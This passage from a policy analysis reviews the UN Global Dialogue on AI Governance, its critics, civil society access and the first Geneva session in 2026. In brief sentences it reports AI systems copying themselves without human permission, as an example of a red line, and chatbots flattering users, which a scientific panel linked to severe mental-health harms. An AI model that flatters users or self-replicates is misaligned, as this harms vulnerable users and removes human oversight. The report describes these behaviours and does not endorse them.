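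Finally, the exclusion of military AI removes some of the most dangerous uses from the agenda, and Chatham House asked how the forum would treat technology with both civilian and military applications. A month after the Assembly ruled the subject out, Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue could not achieve its purposes unless it addressed the need for clear rules on military AI. The best defence of the exclusion is that governments already discuss military AI elsewhere and might have deadlocked a new forum over it. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mentions a UN expert group in Geneva that has worked on autonomous weapons for over a decade. The group's experience is a reason to leave the subject to specialists, though it also shows that they can be slow. In the Council debate, Guterres was still calling for a ban on autonomous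 weapons that operate without human control.

Given these objections, the Global Dialogue is very unlikely to restrain a company or a government directly. The objections don't settle whether a yearly meeting could influence what governments do at home, and the optimists had little evidence on that either. Chatham House did not name a norm that the forum might establish. CSIS thought the launch mattered mainly as a "symbolic signal of political will", and counted broad participation and worthwhile conversation as achievements at this stage. These achievements benefit the many countries that belonged to none of the smaller AI groupings, but they don't require anyone to change a policy.

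The warmest support came from Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy. In *The U.N.’s AI Turning Point*, an essay published in TIME earlier in the week of the launch, he called the new bodies "scaffolding" that could adapt and last. He recalled that governments had waited to regulate social media until the damage was done. This is a good argument for acting early on AI, but a weaker one for this forum, which cannot make the kind of rules that social media lacked. Dhar also attached conditions to his support. He wanted the Scientific Panel to include people from well beyond a few governments and powerful companies, and he wanted sources of finance with longer horizons than venture capital.

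### Complaints about access

Many civil society groups wanted the forum to succeed but complained that they had too little influence over it. Rahimi-Midani warned that it could become an "intergovernmental echo chamber", counting only two short consultations with outsiders in eight months, a figure that leaves out written contributions. At the February session, Laura O'Brien of the digital rights group Access Now limited herself to four points to save time and referred diplomats to a written submission (*Oral Statement*, 2025). It is hard to tell whether anyone acted on such submissions. Mishra and Manger report that many groups saw little evidence that their contributions had influenced the earlier negotiations on the Global Digital Compact.

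ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation focused on freedom of expression, took part in both sessions. The first recommendation in its *Informal consultations with stakeholders* (2025) was to involve all stakeholders in governing AI. In April, its *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) addressed practical details. The signatories asked for "more inclusive and safe venues such as Geneva", because of the risks that activists from developing countries face, and wanted to know who would use the forum's outputs and how. The Assembly later chose to alternate between Geneva and New York, which partly met the first request. Chatham House warned that visas and travel costs could be a barrier in both cities.

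According to Rahimi-Midani, ARTICLE 19 also warned that the two bodies risked "symbolic inclusion" unless they were explicitly based on human rights and gender equity. The resolution makes human rights a topic and mentions gender, but neither provision gives activists speaking time. A month after the launch, at a UN town hall for outside groups, ARTICLE 19 (2025) was still asking officials to consider letting participants suggest topics for future meetings.

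### The call for enforceable limits

Other campaigners wanted much more than better access. On 22 September Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting marking the organisation's 80th anniversary. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, The Jakarta Post's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines'* (2025) reported. They urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

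A red line is a specific prohibition that applies in all circumstances. It can cover what people do with AI, such as using it for mass surveillance, or how a system behaves, such as copying itself without human permission. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples of both but does not endorse a particular list, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats.

| | Global Dialogue | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
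|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Discuss AI governance and share good practice | Prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours |
| Intended result | A yearly summary, and common understandings in 2027 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Enforcement | None | A treaty, national regulators and an international verification body |
| Military AI | Excluded | Examples include nuclear command and autonomous weapons |

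The campaign's demand is more ambitious than anything in resolution 79/325 and much harder to meet. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of the idea, describes two difficulties. Regulators need definitions precise enough to test, and self-replication is easier to define that precisely than a vague behaviour such as seeking power. Developers would then have to prove before release that their systems would not cross the line, because punishment afterwards cannot reverse a permanent loss of human control. The article concedes that developers of many current language models probably could not prove this. A strict red line on behaviour might therefore keep existing products off the market, which helps explain why governments found it easier to agree on a forum.

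The campaign still hoped to use the Global Dialogue. One route it proposed was for the forum to consult scientists, companies and civil society, then set out clear red lines in an outcome document in Geneva in July 2026. But that session could produce only a Co-Chairs' summary, and the talks on common understandings would come after the campaign's deadline. The campaign's proposed next steps were also more modest than its main demand, since by the end of 2026 states would have invited or launched negotiations on red lines but not necessarily finished them.

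Some governments have since moved in the campaign's direction. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, Euronews' headline *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) suggested a target well after that deadline.

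## How the hopes and doubts compare with the first session in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met for its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its Co-Chairs were Egriselda López, the ambassador of El Salvador, and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassador of Estonia. Several predictions from the week of the launch can now be compared with what happened.

The comparison can only be rough, because there has been one session and nobody can observe what governments would have done about AI without the forum. Many of the published accounts also come from participants. Finlay (2026), who wrote *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, was one of the leaders of the safety discussion. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) includes a debrief held immediately after the session. Participants know what happened in the room, but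 few are likely to conclude that the two-day session was a waste of time.

### A seat for every country

Costa Rica's foreign minister had promised at the launch that every member state would take part, and most did. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so at least 30 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same figure, along with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives higher counts of nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN convened all 193 members, which describes who was invited better than who attended.

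Some governments that attended did not get to speak. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the automatic transcript of the second afternoon, has 27 speakers in the governments' segment, 11 of them from African states. The chair then closed the speakers' list and apologised to "those who were not able to speak". Their governments could still email written statements for the UN to publish online.

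Before the session, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* argued that many of the countries that pushed for the forum valued it for its legitimacy. The session gave Malawi, for example, a chance to speak that it doesn't have at the G7, where it has no seat. Its minister said that poor countries had to meet the same high standards as rich ones without the same resources, and so had to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind".

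Most governments got the seat they were promised, but the attendance figures do not test Chatham House's 2025 warning that travel costs and visas could keep people away. The figures do not include reasons for absence, so they cannot show whether the missing governments lacked money, visas or interest. They would also leave out any activist who could not get a visa.

### Scientific evidence for policymakers

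Guterres had described the Scientific Panel as an early-warning system, and the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had been prominent in the week of the launch. The 40 experts completed a preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and presented it in Geneva.

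Tanner and colleagues summarise the panel's findings in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe mental health harms. It found over 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary.

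Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the panel's evidence. This fits the panel's "non-prescriptive" mandate, but it leaves the hardest step, deciding what to do, to governments. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

Few governments used the report in their speeches, at least on the second afternoon. Of the 27 speakers in the United Nations transcript, only those from the EU, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Namibia mentioned the panel, and none cited a particular finding. But the report had come out only days earlier.

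Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, emphasized it much more. He cited the panel's conclusion that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. He also pointed out that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems but would still suffer if something went wrong. He therefore saw closing the AI divide and managing the risks as a single task. This argument was useful for that audience because governments had been the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the session, while most other groups had put safety first.

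The panel also faces doubts about its independence. Two days after the presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Tanner and colleagues cite their article.

The UN delivered a scientific report in time for the session, as promised. One report is not enough to judge whether the evidence will influence policy, and the early signs are modest.

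### Washington's refusal

In September 2025 it was unclear whether Michael Kratsios had rejected all global governance of AI or only centralized control. He settled the question at a summit in New Delhi the following February, when he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also recalled Vice President JD Vance's attempt a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. The same month, Kratsios accused the Global Dialogue of maintaining an atmosphere of fear.

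The American position had softened slightly by the summer. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that a State Department official still opposed global standards but was open to some coordination. The United States had stayed away from the launch, but in July it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to Geneva, while many other countries sent ministers.

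Strickland promoted the adoption of AI and the export of American technology, and the transcript of her speech does not mention the UN. She argued that because industry knows the state and direction of AI development and government does not, voluntary cooperation was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges. Later that afternoon, Tallinn listed the same knowledge gap among the main problems governments needed to address.

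The prediction that American hostility would empty the forum was therefore wrong. CSIS's narrower claim, that the forum would matter less without the leading AI power, has held up better. The United States put more effort into Pax Silica, its own initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, than into the forum. Less than two weeks before the Geneva session, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington on a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, China's rival project. The United States and China also held bilateral talks on AI outside the UN in autumn 2026.

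Other governments have taken part in both these groupings and the UN. Costa Rica, which co-led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Geneva session, both joined Pax Silica in June. The risk for the Global Dialogue is that its members will keep attending but do their serious business elsewhere. Tanner and colleagues also report that AI policy specialists at a private meeting on 23 July agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances of progress.

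### Practical results

The Group of 77 and China had asked at the launch for outcomes that countries could implement. In Geneva, India's minister called the Global Dialogue "a deciding forum", but it had no decisions to take. Its formal result was an 18-page summary, which the Co-Chairs released on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes:

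- AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects, and countries need the capacity to develop and govern it as well as access to it.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them requires sustained investment.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

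Hardly anyone at the launch would have objected to any of these, though human rights is the most contentious. EJIL: Talk! notes that the Group of 77 and China did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and that Japan and Türkiye did not mention them either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly wanted AI policy to rest on international human rights law. India, Indonesia and Mozambique all endorsed human rights when they spoke for themselves, so the divide is not simply between rich and poor countries. But a summary that nobody negotiated cannot show whether the bloc accepts human rights as a basis for common rules. The Co-Chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

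Chatham House was more hopeful about a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which it presented as a proposal from the session. Under it, the UN would connect existing initiatives without becoming a regulator, and smaller coalitions would pool computing power or agree on standards for tasks such as detecting deepfakes. In the UN's programme, though, the phrase was the title of the closing plenary, which was meant for reflecting on the earlier discussions. Chatham House compared the approach to the climate panel and the UN agencies for aviation and health. The comparison is generous, because the two agencies are based on treaties and have large permanent staffs.

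The most concrete version, so far only a suggestion, came from Costa Rica, which called for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would use the same terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible incident reports and testing methods that work in several languages. None of this requires the United States and China to trust each other, and it would save companies from certifying the same product repeatedly. It would also bring back part of the incident-sharing that the Assembly dropped in 2025.

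Funding has been slower to appear. More than nine months after Guterres raised the idea of a capacity fund at the launch, Pakistan's minister was still asking governments to consider "the proposed Global Fund for AI", and Zimbabwe and Namibia were also calling for a fund. In Geneva, UN agencies presented an expanded online directory of their AI work, which may help ministries find training courses but does not provide money for electricity or chips. A UNESCO official said it covered 623 initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body.

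The gap in AI use between the global North and South may be growing. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the closing plenary that 27 per cent of working-age people in the North used AI, compared with 15 per cent in the South. He expected the North's rate to be more than double the South's within a year if trends continued.

The hope for practical outcomes has mostly failed so far, as the forum's limited powers made likely.

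### The place of civil society

Rahimi-Midani had feared an "intergovernmental echo chamber", but outside groups had much better access than that. The organisers held only two short sessions for these groups in 2025, but then ran six months of consultations before Geneva and received over 1,500 written submissions. More than 1,000 organisations outside government attended, although CADE's figure includes companies and international bodies. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called the forum a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation were shrinking.

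Critics also had prominent places in the programme. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network with members in some 60 countries, told the closing plenary, "do not be afraid of red lines". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned against treating participation as "a side event or a consultation exercise". She wanted the experiences of workers and others affected by AI to count as evidence, with clear routes into decision-making.

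There is less sign of civil society's influence. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes how, after the session, civil society groups asked the Co-Chairs to include specific prohibitions in their summary. These covered biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. No such prohibition is among the four areas of convergence. Child protection is, but Guterres and the G7's leaders had also promoted it, so campaigners cannot take all the credit.

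The fear of exclusion was too pessimistic, but the older complaint that officials listen politely and then carry on as before still looks reasonable. The common understandings will be a harder test, because resolution 79/325 reserves the consultations on them for governments.

### Preparations for New York

The second session will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's President appointed two ambassadors as its Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They will have another annual report from the Scientific Panel, which has also begun publishing shorter briefs on particular themes.

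Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, who could record disagreements without resolving them. They must seek common understandings in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation argues that success will depend on the months between the sessions, and that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. Tallinn said in Geneva that yearly governance was a problem because AI was advancing every quarter and would soon advance every month.

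Governments' positions have also changed since July. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Türkiye's president used the General Assembly in September to call for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of the most advanced systems, but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Williams and Cha will have to find wording that suits governments like these as well as the United States, which said in August 2025 that there was no need for the consultations.
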